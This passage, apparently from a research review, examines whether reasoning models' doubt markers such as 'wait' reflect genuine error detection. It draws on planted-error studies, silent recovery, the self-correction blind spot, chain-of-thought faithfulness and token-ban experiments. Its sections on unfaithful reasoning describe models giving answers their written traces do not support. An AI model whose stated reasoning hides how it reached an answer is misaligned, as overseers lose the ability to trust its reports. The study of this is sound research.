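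The same marker can thus be weak evidence of an error on easy material and fairly strong evidence on material the model gets wrong half the time. The example also shows that a large gain in sensitivity can leave the evidence from a single "wait" almost unchanged. The gain is easier to see in steps that no "wait" follows. When half of all steps are wrong, the chance that such a step is wrong falls from 40% to 26%, because the trained model says "wait" after more of the planted errors.

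### When false alarms make sense

With 5% of steps wrong, 87% of the trained model's "waits" would be false alarms. That need not be a fault, since a well-adjusted system can produce frequent false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains that bodies often react to dangers that are not there because responses such as coughing or anxiety usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real threat can be disastrous.

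The same reasoning applies to rechecking a step. Let M be the cost of missing an error and W the cost of a wasted check, and assume that a check always finds an error if there is one. With a 5% error rate the odds before any marker are 1 to 19, and a likelihood ratio of 2.9 raises them to 2.9 to 19. Checking after every "wait" pays, compared with ignoring the word, if

M / W > 19 / 2.9 ≈ 6.6.

A missed error only has to be about 6.6 times as bad as a wasted check for checking to be worthwhile. The ratio could easily be higher in a long calculation, where one wrong number spoils everything after it and a check takes a sentence or two. If half the steps were wrong, checking would be worthwhile even if a missed error were less bad than a wasted check.

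We can use this calculation to decide whether to act on the markers, but not to judge whether the model writes them at the best threshold. The ratio of 2.9 is an average over strong and weak evidence, while the best threshold depends on the weakest evidence that still produces a marker. Under the equal-width assumption, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e^(d′ × c). After RL-Zero that is about 1.01, so with 5% errors the threshold would be ideal only if a missed error were around 19 times as bad as a wasted check. If it were 10 times as bad, acting on every "wait" would still be better than ignoring them all, but a model that wrote "wait" somewhat less readily would do better. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is and on the value of each of the four possible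 outcomes.

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* shows that a criterion (c) of exactly zero maximizes the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate, however common the signal is. After training, c for OLMo-3's "wait" was almost exactly zero, though nothing in the training is known to have targeted this gap. With its better sensitivity, the trained model could instead have kept the base model's hit rate of 47.1% and lowered its false-alarm rate to about 9%.

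Training may well favour hits, because when the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless check does not lower it unless the check turns a right answer wrong or uses up the space allowed for the response. Checking often is then a sensible policy to learn. But both this policy and habit would produce false alarms, so we cannot distinguish prudent caution from imitation by the rates alone. Caution should at least vary with risk, with more checks on hard steps and few on trivial ones. Some of OLMo-3's behaviour after RL-Zero does not fit that pattern well. It wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", and its use of "wait" rose steeply on grade-school problems.

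A d′ near zero would be more telling, because it would mean that the marker carries no information about the planted errors, however serious it is to miss one. Checks that begin with the marker would be no more likely to land on a planted error than checks at random places. Even then, the model might register errors without writing a marker. Phan and colleagues obtained right answers after corrupted traces, which suggests this possibility.

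### How far the rates travel

Kou and colleagues planted only arithmetic errors, which may be the easiest kind for models to spot. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked several models to locate the first wrong step in finished solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model fine-tuned on R1's traces, found it in 89.4% of multi-step arithmetic problems but only 31.4% of logical deductions and 30.7% of word-sorting tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 91.0%, 82.7% and 64.3% on the same tasks. Finding an error when told to look for one is different from noticing it unprompted, but these gaps make it risky to apply a d′ measured on arithmetic to other kinds of reasoning.

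The two-sentence window misses late detections, and the word search doesn't check what a marker refers to. A "wait" used to question the method counts as a hit if the prefix contains an error. A model could also point out the error in words outside the list, such as "that should be 408", which the program would score as a miss.

Sampling settings also affect how often a model produces words of doubt. A language model's temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. When Kou's team lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6, the final RL-Zero model's use of "wait" rose from about 12 to 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the base model's rate hardly changed. Hit and false-alarm rates would probably change as well, so anyone relying on them needs to measure them at the settings in use.

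The most serious limitation is that the model did not make the planted errors. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where it assigns a high probability to the wrong continuation, and those should be the hardest for it to detect. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between correcting planted errors and correcting the model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

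To test the models, the researchers cut off solutions just after their first error and let the models continue. Some errors were planted by the program that had generated the training errors, and others occurred naturally in solutions from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the planted errors but 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, another model's rate fell from 83% to 20%. In the best case, also on multiplication, the rate fell from 100% to 78%.

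The natural errors were familiar in form. For multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error program exactly reproduced more than 95% of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise planted errors but not the errors they were prone to in a given context. These were small models trained on artificial mistakes. OLMo-3 had no such training, so its gap between planted and natural errors could be much smaller. Still, a hit rate of 73.7% for planted errors may well overstate how often "wait" follows the model's own errors.

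Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without special reasoning training often corrected the mistake in the user's message but not in their own reply. On grade-school word problems, they wrote 179.5% more correction markers when the mistake appeared to be the user's. Reasoning models showed little or no difference in accuracy between the two placements. Tsui cautions that the size of the effect depends on the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the rates for OLMo-3.

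### Surprise as a rival explanation

A planted error is improbable as well as wrong. Because the paired test changes both correctness and probability, its d′ could measure sensitivity to surprising text rather than to errors. Similarly, model A might flag 398 only because the number is unexpected.

Models respond measurably to surprise. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared models' output entropy, the spread of their probability over possible next tokens, as they read their own text and text from other models. Each of five chat models had lower entropy while reading its own responses than while reading anyone else's. Part of the effect came from an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token had been, and altering this representation changed the entropy. An unexpected number could therefore make the model less certain about the next token, which might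 make "wait" more likely.

Training can strengthen such reactions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, G. and Lindsey found essentially no difference in entropy between the model's own text and foreign text at the base stage. A difference appeared with fine-tuning and widened somewhat with reinforcement learning. A later checkpoint may therefore write more markers after planted errors because it has become more responsive to foreign text. This explanation fits Kou's results poorly, though. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning hardly changed the markers' sensitivity in the Think models. It did change their sensitivity in RL-Zero, which G. and Lindsey did not examine. They also did not measure expressions of doubt.

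Models seem less likely to report explicitly that someone has tampered with their text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether 14 models could recognise replies that experimenters had substituted for the originals in a conversation.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected replaced replies with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked directly. When simply continuing the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so at all. The study replaced whole replies rather than single reasoning steps, but if surprise at inserted text makes a model write "wait", the model probably doesn't need to conclude first that the text is foreign.

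The best behavioural evidence for the objection comes from von Recum and colleagues. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models, altered them at five points and let each model continue its own trace. The alterations included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a correct step written by a different model. A language model then judged whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did.

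Doubt rose after all of these insertions, including the correct step. One model raised a false alarm when given a correct step from another model, replying "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explaining why. The Wikipedia paragraph and the random characters also provoked strong doubt, but they are weaker evidence for the surprise account. A passage about the American Civil War in the middle of an algebra problem is a fault in the trace, so a model that objects to it has noticed a real problem, though not a wrong calculation.

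The correct foreign step raised the least doubt. Foreign or unexpected text therefore seems to account for some markers of doubt, and wrongness may account for more. The comparison does not show how much more, because the wrong steps were probably also more surprising than the correct ones, and von Recum and colleagues did not match them for probability.

Tone also affects the count. When the experimenters paraphrased all the reasoning so far in a more assertive style without changing its content, only 7.6% of the following sentences expressed doubt, about half the usual share. The models apparently continued in the style of the preceding text. A confidently worded prefix could therefore lower both hits and false alarms, shifting the criterion without any change in the model.

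### Controls that would separate the two

Surprise and error detection are hard to separate in arithmetic because a wrong sum is surprising to a competent model because it is wrong. A process that responds to this surprise meets the functional definition of error monitoring for these errors, but it would be a crude monitor that predictably flags correct steps that are unusual and misses wrong steps that look natural. Four kinds of step expose these failures.

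| Step in the trace | If only surprise matters | If only wrongness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and expected: 340 + 68 = 408 | Few markers | Few markers |
| Correct but unexpected: 480 − 72 = 408, with no notice of the change of method | Many | Few |
| Wrong and unexpected: a typical planted error | Many | Many |
| Wrong but expected: a mistake the model itself often makes | Few | Many |

Kou and colleagues compare the first kind of step with the third, and both accounts predict the same result for that comparison. The correct foreign step in von Recum's study approximates the second kind.

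To build the missing comparisons, an experimenter can calculate the surprise of a step from the model's own probabilities, by adding up −log p over its tokens. Correct and wrong steps can then be paired at equal surprise. A regression offers another check:

log-odds of a marker = a + b₁ × surprise + b₂ × error,

where "error" is 1 for a wrong step and 0 for a correct one. If b₂ stays clearly above zero across a range of problems, errors matter beyond their improbability. The same outside model should write both the correct and the wrong steps, so that an unfamiliar style cannot explain the difference. The experimenter should also match how awkward the next step is, because dividing 398 by 8 is harder than dividing 408 by 8, and difficulty alone might prompt a "wait".

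The fourth row is hard to interpret because a model that misses its own common mistakes may have no error monitoring, or may simply not know the right answer. Tsui's design suggests first showing the model each mistake in a user's message and keeping only the mistakes it corrects there. In his tests on naturally occurring errors, this left between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so the experiment would need to start with many mistakes.

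## Errors that pass without a marker

When a model writes no marker after a planted error, the paired test records only a miss. The model may still reach the right answer without correcting its trace, which is called silent recovery, or it may never repair the error.

Researchers have interpreted silent recovery in opposite ways. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of the experiment, which inserts a mistake into a model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and checks whether its final answer changes. In that study, an unchanged answer suggested that the model was ignoring its written reasoning. Phan and colleagues instead took correct answers after planted errors as a sign that the model had noticed the mistake.

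### Right answers after wrong traces

For each problem, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening of a trace, make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step and stop. The tested model then continued the trace and wrote its answer. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, three models fine-tuned on R1's traces gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases even though the trace ended in a wrong result. The trace itself recovered from the error in fewer than 6% of cases. On the harder MATH-500 problems, such silent recoveries made up 41–59% of cases.

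Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, showed much more of its error correction in its trace. It recovered visibly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. It recovered silently in another 20.1% of GSM8K cases and either 10.8% or 5.8% of MATH-500 cases; the study's main text and appendix give different figures for MATH-500.

The study calls recoveries within the trace explicit, but it sorted traces by their conclusions, not their wording. A trace that replaces 6 with 7 without comment therefore counts as explicit, and a trace full of "wait" counts as silent if it ends in the wrong result. The figures show whether the models corrected the error before or after the end of the trace, not how often they wrote markers.

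Without planted errors, models rarely gave a right answer after a wrong trace. This happened on at most 1.9% of all problems for every model and problem set, partly because most traces were correct. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model had the highest rate. On GSM8K, 17.5% of its traces reached a wrong conclusion, and it then gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases. With planted errors it did so 55% of the time, but the two rates cover different sets of problems. A model's own errors cluster on problems it finds hard, while planted errors fall mostly on problems it would otherwise solve. Detecting the error and solving the problem again should both work less well on hard problems, so the difference in rates doesn't show which of the two the model is doing.

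### Memory, detection or a fresh solution

A model might also give the right answer because it has memorised it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding silently corrected mistakes in natural traces only where the test questions had probably been in the training data. To check for memorised answers, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. The R1 models still recovered silently in 69–72% of cases, which memorised answers cannot explain. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20.1% to 48.7%. Phan and colleagues had asked GPT-5 for reasoning that was easy to follow, so the new problems may have been easier.

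The model may also solve the problem afresh when it writes its answer, which is harder to rule out. After the trace, these models often write a second, tidier solution instead of just stating a result. In the example with the planted error 3 + 4 = 6, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The final answer includes the line 3 + 4 = 7 after both the corrupted trace and the model's normal, correct trace, in nearly the same layout. The model redid the addition in both cases, much as model B checks its sum out of habit in the seating problem.

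The researchers varied the experiment to test this explanation. The table shows silent recovery on GSM8K for three of the four models.

| Change to the experiment | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 55.1% | 74.0% |
| Question hidden while the model writes its answer | 12.1% | 41.4% | 66.8% |
| Answer has to begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12.2% | 31.6% | 62.6% |
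| Trace closed straight after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0% | 21.8% | 30.3% |

Hiding the question leaves the model with only the corrupted trace, but that trace still contains the numbers. In the example, it includes the 16 eggs collected, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for muffins and the price, which is enough to solve the problem again. The result shows that the model reads the trace, its only source for the numbers, but a model can read the numbers without detecting that they were added wrongly.

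The required opening encourages the model to follow its thinking but does not force it to. In the example, the model wrote "Based on my thinking above," and then 3 + 4 = 7, which contradicted the thinking it had just cited. The phrase did reduce silent recovery, especially on MATH-500, where the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 53.8% to 32.2%. We would expect this drop if some of the recoveries came from the model setting the trace aside.

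Closing the trace immediately after the error produced the highest recovery rates on GSM8K. Part of Qwen3-4B's increase comes from how recoveries are counted, because repairs it would have made in the trace can now appear only in the answer. But that doesn't account for the full rise to 80.5%, since its silent and explicit recoveries originally totalled about 63%. The model did better when it had less faulty working to read, which is at least as consistent with solving the problem afresh as with detecting the error.

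Adding "Wait" lowered silent recovery on GSM8K because, the researchers explain, it let models fix the error in the trace. But in the printed example, the model continued with "that doesn't seem right" but used the wrong 6 again, confirmed $20 and closed the trace. It then gave the correct answer, $18, without expressing any doubt about the $20.

None of the variants rules out the model solving the problem from scratch, although Phan and colleagues conclude that they do. Their separate evidence from activations, including a direction they call a critique vector, doesn't depend on these variants. A better behavioural test would require the model to give only a number, with no working, straight after the corrupted trace, and compare its accuracy with that on the question alone. If it did better after the corrupted trace, it would have to be using and repairing that trace.

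### Repairs with and without comment

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) described silent recovery in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, although Phan and colleagues later believed it was undocumented. Yee, Li and colleagues changed a number in a correct solution and let the model continue. They confirmed by hand that the error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through, and then separated recoveries that mentioned the error from those that didn't.

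All three models recovered more often from large errors, where the number was off by 101, than from errors of 1. GPT-4 commented on more of the large errors and silently repaired fewer of them. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase was in silent repairs. Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce recovery with and without comment. A single error signal could also explain GPT-4's results, if the model commented only when the signal was strong. Claude's results are harder to explain that way, because it commented on slightly fewer of the more obvious errors and silently repaired many more. So for at least some models, we can't assume that the errors they don't comment on are the subtle ones.

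### The self-correction blind spot

If a model never repairs an error, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui's comparison of errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply helps to separate these possibilities. He calls the gap between the two results the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

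Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer, so a silent repair counts as a correction. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.2% when the error was the user's and 1.9% when it was its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the mean blind spot was 64.5%. Anthropic's commercial models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

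Because the measure is a ratio, it can hide how capable the model is. On a harder set of errors, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.1% and 2.0%, which gives a similar blind spot of 88.9%, although the model could seldom correct these errors even in the user's message.

On the easiest set, which has errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, models corrected on average 91.0% of errors in the user's message and 49.9% in their own reply. Ignorance can't explain this difference. But the model has to write a new reply after a user's message, whereas it can stop after its own "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to keep writing.

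Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common collections for ordinary fine-tuning, the median example contains no correction markers, while in one large collection of reasoning traces it contains 170. After he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the GSM8K errors, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was its own and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's. The fall also narrows the measured gap, but most of the narrowing comes from the model's improvement on its own errors.

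### What an added "Wait" shows

Tsui also appended "Wait" to the faulty replies, without further training. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. On the GSM8K errors, the models' mean accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6% when the error was in their own reply, compared with 88.1% when it was in the user's message. Appending "But" or "However" instead raised accuracy on the models' own errors to about 61% and 60%, respectively. All three words keep the reply from ending at the error, which may explain part of their effect, though "Wait" did considerably better than the other two.

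The models evidently could correct these errors but were not doing so. This doesn't show that a model which writes "wait" unprompted has found an error, because here the experimenter chose the word, as in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's test. The experiment measures how often a model reaches the right answer after an error and an added "Wait". That share can be high even if the model's own markers have equal hit and false-alarm rates, as model B's do. Tsui's test set also contains only faulty replies, so it can't show how often an added "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

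Tsui also recorded how reasoning models continued when he added nothing after an error in their own reply. On the GSM8K errors, QwQ-32B began with "Wait," in 72.5% of cases. Qwen3-32B's most common first word was "The", at 28.8%. There are no comparable figures for correct replies, so we can't tell how often QwQ's "Wait" was a response to the error.

### A mathematical account and its assumptions

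Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state h and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes more tokens. They multiply together the effects of the individual steps:

F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1}.

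The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. If ρ is below 1, repeated applications of F eventually shrink any disturbance. By the central theorem, a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. In the experiments, two models with ordinary fine-tuning had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. These results agree with the theorem, but any other property that differs between the two kinds of training would separate these models just as well.

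The theorem assumes that each step can magnify a disturbance only by a bounded amount, that one direction of growth dominates, and that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth change. The last assumption is a poor fit for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, because this kind of addition links successive layers at one token, not successive tokens. The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance to its state and the user's error as a token in the text, whereas both errors are text in Tsui's experiment. Finally, the proof assumes that a model can detect a disturbance if it fades. But a fading disturbance could equally mean that the error stops affecting the model without being detected, which would look more like silent recovery.

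A second theorem concerns markers. It gives each marker a sensitivity κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the internal state, and states that the marker triggers correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The proof first derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be below this threshold, and then reverses it without adequate justification. Petrova and Vejsiu say the formula recovers Tsui's 89.3% reduction because "Wait" has a sensitivity of about 0.243, above the threshold of 0.026 when ρ is 0.95. But according to their first theorem, a model with that ρ has no blind spot to reduce. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is at least 1, which is where the blind spot is supposed to exist. In any case, the inequality could show only whether a marker works, not how often. The theory therefore doesn't yet explain the blind spot or the effect of "Wait".

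### Recognising a bad line of thought and leaving it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a long stretch of the trace is useless, rather than a single sum being wrong in otherwise intact reasoning. They used four kinds of text: rambling with no information, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer. Five R1-distilled models with 7 to 70 billion parameters first judged whether each text was helpful. In a separate test, the researchers placed the same text at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue.

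The larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked about it, but usually carried on with it when it appeared in their own trace. Accuracy fell with every kind of inserted text, by up to 92% of its original level. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although the larger models were better at recognising such text.

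The models were poor at recognising attempts that ended in a wrong answer, even when the researchers asked them to judge whether the attempt was correct. They may have failed to recover from these attempts because they did not detect the error. The clear cases of a model recognising a problem but not recovering from it involve text on the wrong subject, which a model can identify by comparing it with the question.

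Yang and colleagues also read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's traces that began with a short piece of unrelated reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model had at least one "aha moment" in which it stopped to re-evaluate, but it checked only details of the unrelated problem. In 16 of the 30 successes, it realised in the trace that it was working on the wrong question. In another nine, it recovered only in the final response, by reasoning from the actual question. Those nine cases show that an R1-distilled model sometimes solves a problem afresh after a bad trace, which is the explanation Phan and colleagues were trying to exclude.

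Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong attempts and for complete solutions to the altered question, but to at most about half its normal level. This effect is much weaker than that of "Wait" in Tsui's experiment, probably in part because his models had to reconsider one faulty answer or solution, while these had to abandon a long line of reasoning.

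Von Recum and colleagues found much better recovery. They object that Yang's experiment, unlike theirs, did not use the model's own trace. For each altered trace, they sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. By this standard, the models recovered in most cases, and larger models did better. But the researchers used only problems all nine models could solve, and most alterations affected a single step, so the model usually still had correct earlier work to return to. Early alterations did more harm, which fits the poor results when the whole trace so far is unhelpful. Recovering from some kinds of alteration also more than tripled the length of the trace.

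More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, without outside feedback, weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A simpler version is that a strong model's remaining errors are on problems it finds hard, so a second attempt is also likely to fail. A model's stated confidence also gives little warning of an error. When Yuan and colleagues had models rate their confidence out of 5, the average was 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

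## Deleting the words and altering the steps

Tsui improved models' answers by adding a "Wait" that the models had not written. In the reverse experiment, researchers stop a model from writing the word and measure whether its answers get worse. Most of them want shorter traces that take less compute, but their results are also evidence about what the markers do.

### How to ban a word

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

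p(token) = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

To ban a token, the experimenter sets its score to minus infinity or to a very large negative number. Its probability becomes zero, and the other tokens share the probability it had in proportion to their own. Suppose that after "340 + 68 = 398" in the seating problem, a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6, "So" 0.3 and "That" 0.1. Banning "Wait" raises "So" to 0.75 and "That" to 0.25.

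The ban takes effect only after the network has scored the possible next tokens. Whatever in the activations made "Wait" likely at that point remains available when the network computes later tokens. So if the network would have written "Wait" because it had detected an error, banning the word doesn't undo the detection.

### Shorter traces, similar scores

The best-known ban is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested on five series of reasoning models in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They chose the words to ban from those that appeared frequently in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "check", "verify", "now", "other" and "any". For each model, they banned every token that contained a listed word, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which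 contains "oh".

According to the study's abstract, traces became shorter by "up to 27%–51%". The reductions in text-only mathematics were smaller, between 13% and 31%, and the 51% comes from a model that reasons about images. In the table, AIME is a difficult American school competition, and MMMU-Pro and EMMA-mini are sets of questions with pictures.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Change in length |
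|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro | 61.3% → 58.7% | −51% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.8% → 27.5% | −60% |
| QvQ-72B-Preview | EMMA-mini | 32.0% → 28.0% | −26% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, and each model attempted them five times. QwQ's loss of two points on AIME 2024 is therefore three attempts out of 150. A difference this small could easily be chance, and with so few attempts the test could also miss a real loss of a few points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop on EMMA-mini, where Kimi-VL lost about a fifth of its correct answers.

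Accuracy also fell in smaller Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from the outputs of stronger models. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B, which had learned through reinforcement learning, stayed fairly stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing the words disrupts reasoning in models trained on finished traces because those models depend on the traces' structure. But Qwen3-32B is also more than twice as large as any of the others, so the difference could come from size rather than training.

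Checking continued under the ban. In an algebra example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same result five times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban raises the threshold for reflection. In signal detection terms, the criterion becomes more conservative, and accuracy should hardly suffer if most of the lost checks were false alarms.

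### Are markers different from other common words?

Banning any frequent word might disturb a model, whatever the word means. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, controlled for this by also banning ordinary words. They tested two models fine-tuned on R1's traces, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Their list of more than thirty markers includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", as well as "I", "we", "let" and "using". When a marker has several tokens, the program blocks the last token if the others have just appeared in the text.

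One set of control words was chosen at random, and another matched the markers' frequency. The table shows first-attempt accuracy. MMLU-Pro is a large set of multiple-choice questions from academic subjects.

| Banned words | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Markers | 10.1% | 23.4% | 41.5% |
| Random ordinary words | 7.3% | 20.1% | 39.0% |
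| Ordinary words, matched for frequency | 10.0% | 20.5% | 39.4% |

The smaller model lost five points on AIME without its markers, but it lost just as much without equally frequent ordinary words such as "number" and "which", so the loss is poor evidence that it needed to express doubt. The larger model did better without markers than without the ordinary words, which supports Yu and colleagues' view that markers are a special case. But its gain of 1.8 points on AIME is only about half a problem. Its gain on MMLU-Pro was measured on 12,032 questions, and about a quarter of that gain also appeared when the ordinary words were banned.

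Yu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words. This cut the smaller model's AIME score from 15.1% to 6.7%, but the score was 6.5% when the prompt listed either set of ordinary words instead. Most of the drop evidently came from the instruction itself. The prompt was also unreliable, and on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

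Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify the responses to look for checking without markers. On grade-school problems, almost none of the larger model's reflective responses became unreflective under the token ban, whereas many did under the prompt. In one printed response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. That sentence contains no banned word, but it signals doubt as plainly as "wait" does. At least some of the checking counted as marker-free therefore contains markers that are not on the banned list.

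The gains are largest when the models have many attempts. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is right, and on AIME the token ban raised it from 48.1% to 58.8% for the larger model. Yu and colleagues argue that if the markers were necessary, removing them should have made correct solutions harder to find. This is persuasive for AIME, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but less so for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The prompt raised the small model's Pass@16 there from 64.5% to 81.3%, but some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can score well by varying its guesses.

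### A length limit that may favour the ban

Yu and colleagues allowed each response at most 4,096 tokens. If long traces hit this limit before reaching an answer, a ban that shortens them can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Its AIME 2024 responses averaged 7,410 tokens. Even if all the longer responses had run to the limit and all the others had stopped at exactly 4,096, a share q of short responses would give

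4,096q + 8,192(1 − q) = 7,410, so q ≈ 0.19.

At least 81% of the responses must therefore have been longer than 4,096 tokens. With Ding and colleagues' ban, the average fell to 5,694 tokens, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 39%. So the ban could have allowed many more responses to finish within Yu's limit.

The small model nevertheless lost more accuracy with the ban under the tighter limit, dropping 5.0 points at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 points (from 21.8% to 20.1%) at 8,192. The limit can't explain that loss, since it should have favoured the ban. The word lists may explain it better, because Ding and colleagues banned only eight expressions and left "I", "we" and "let" alone. The 7-billion-parameter model has no matching run with a longer limit, and its small gain on AIME could well come from finishing more attempts.

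NoWait is less exposed to this problem because its limit was 32,768 tokens, about twice the average length of an AIME trace without the ban. It still counted unfinished traces as wrong, which gives shorter traces some advantage.

The small model finished more often, but its average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose only from 43.9% to 44.0%. In Ding and colleagues' error analysis, the share of failures due to excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%. Many attempts that would have run out of space apparently finished with a wrong answer instead.

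The same study suggests one reason such traces become so long. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another one rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Later occurrences may therefore be partly repetition, and banning the first can prevent many that would have followed.

### A ban that did harm

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion about whether models need these words. They measured how much a model's activations at each token reveal about its activations when it reads the correct answer, a quantity called mutual information. In every model they tested, it jumped at only 0.5% to 5% of tokens. Words at these peaks included "Wait" and "Hmm". Banning the peak words clearly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, while banning the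 same number of other tokens at random had little effect.

The difference most likely comes from their list, which also contains "So", "Let", "To", "First", "Since" and "Therefore". For QwQ-32B, the frequent peak words included "the" and "we". These words introduce the next step of an argument, and a model that can't use them may have trouble stating its reasoning at all. Yu and colleagues banned "let" and "we" without harming their larger model on AIME, so the damage more likely comes from words like "so", "since" and "therefore". Banning the doubt words and the connectives separately would show which matter.

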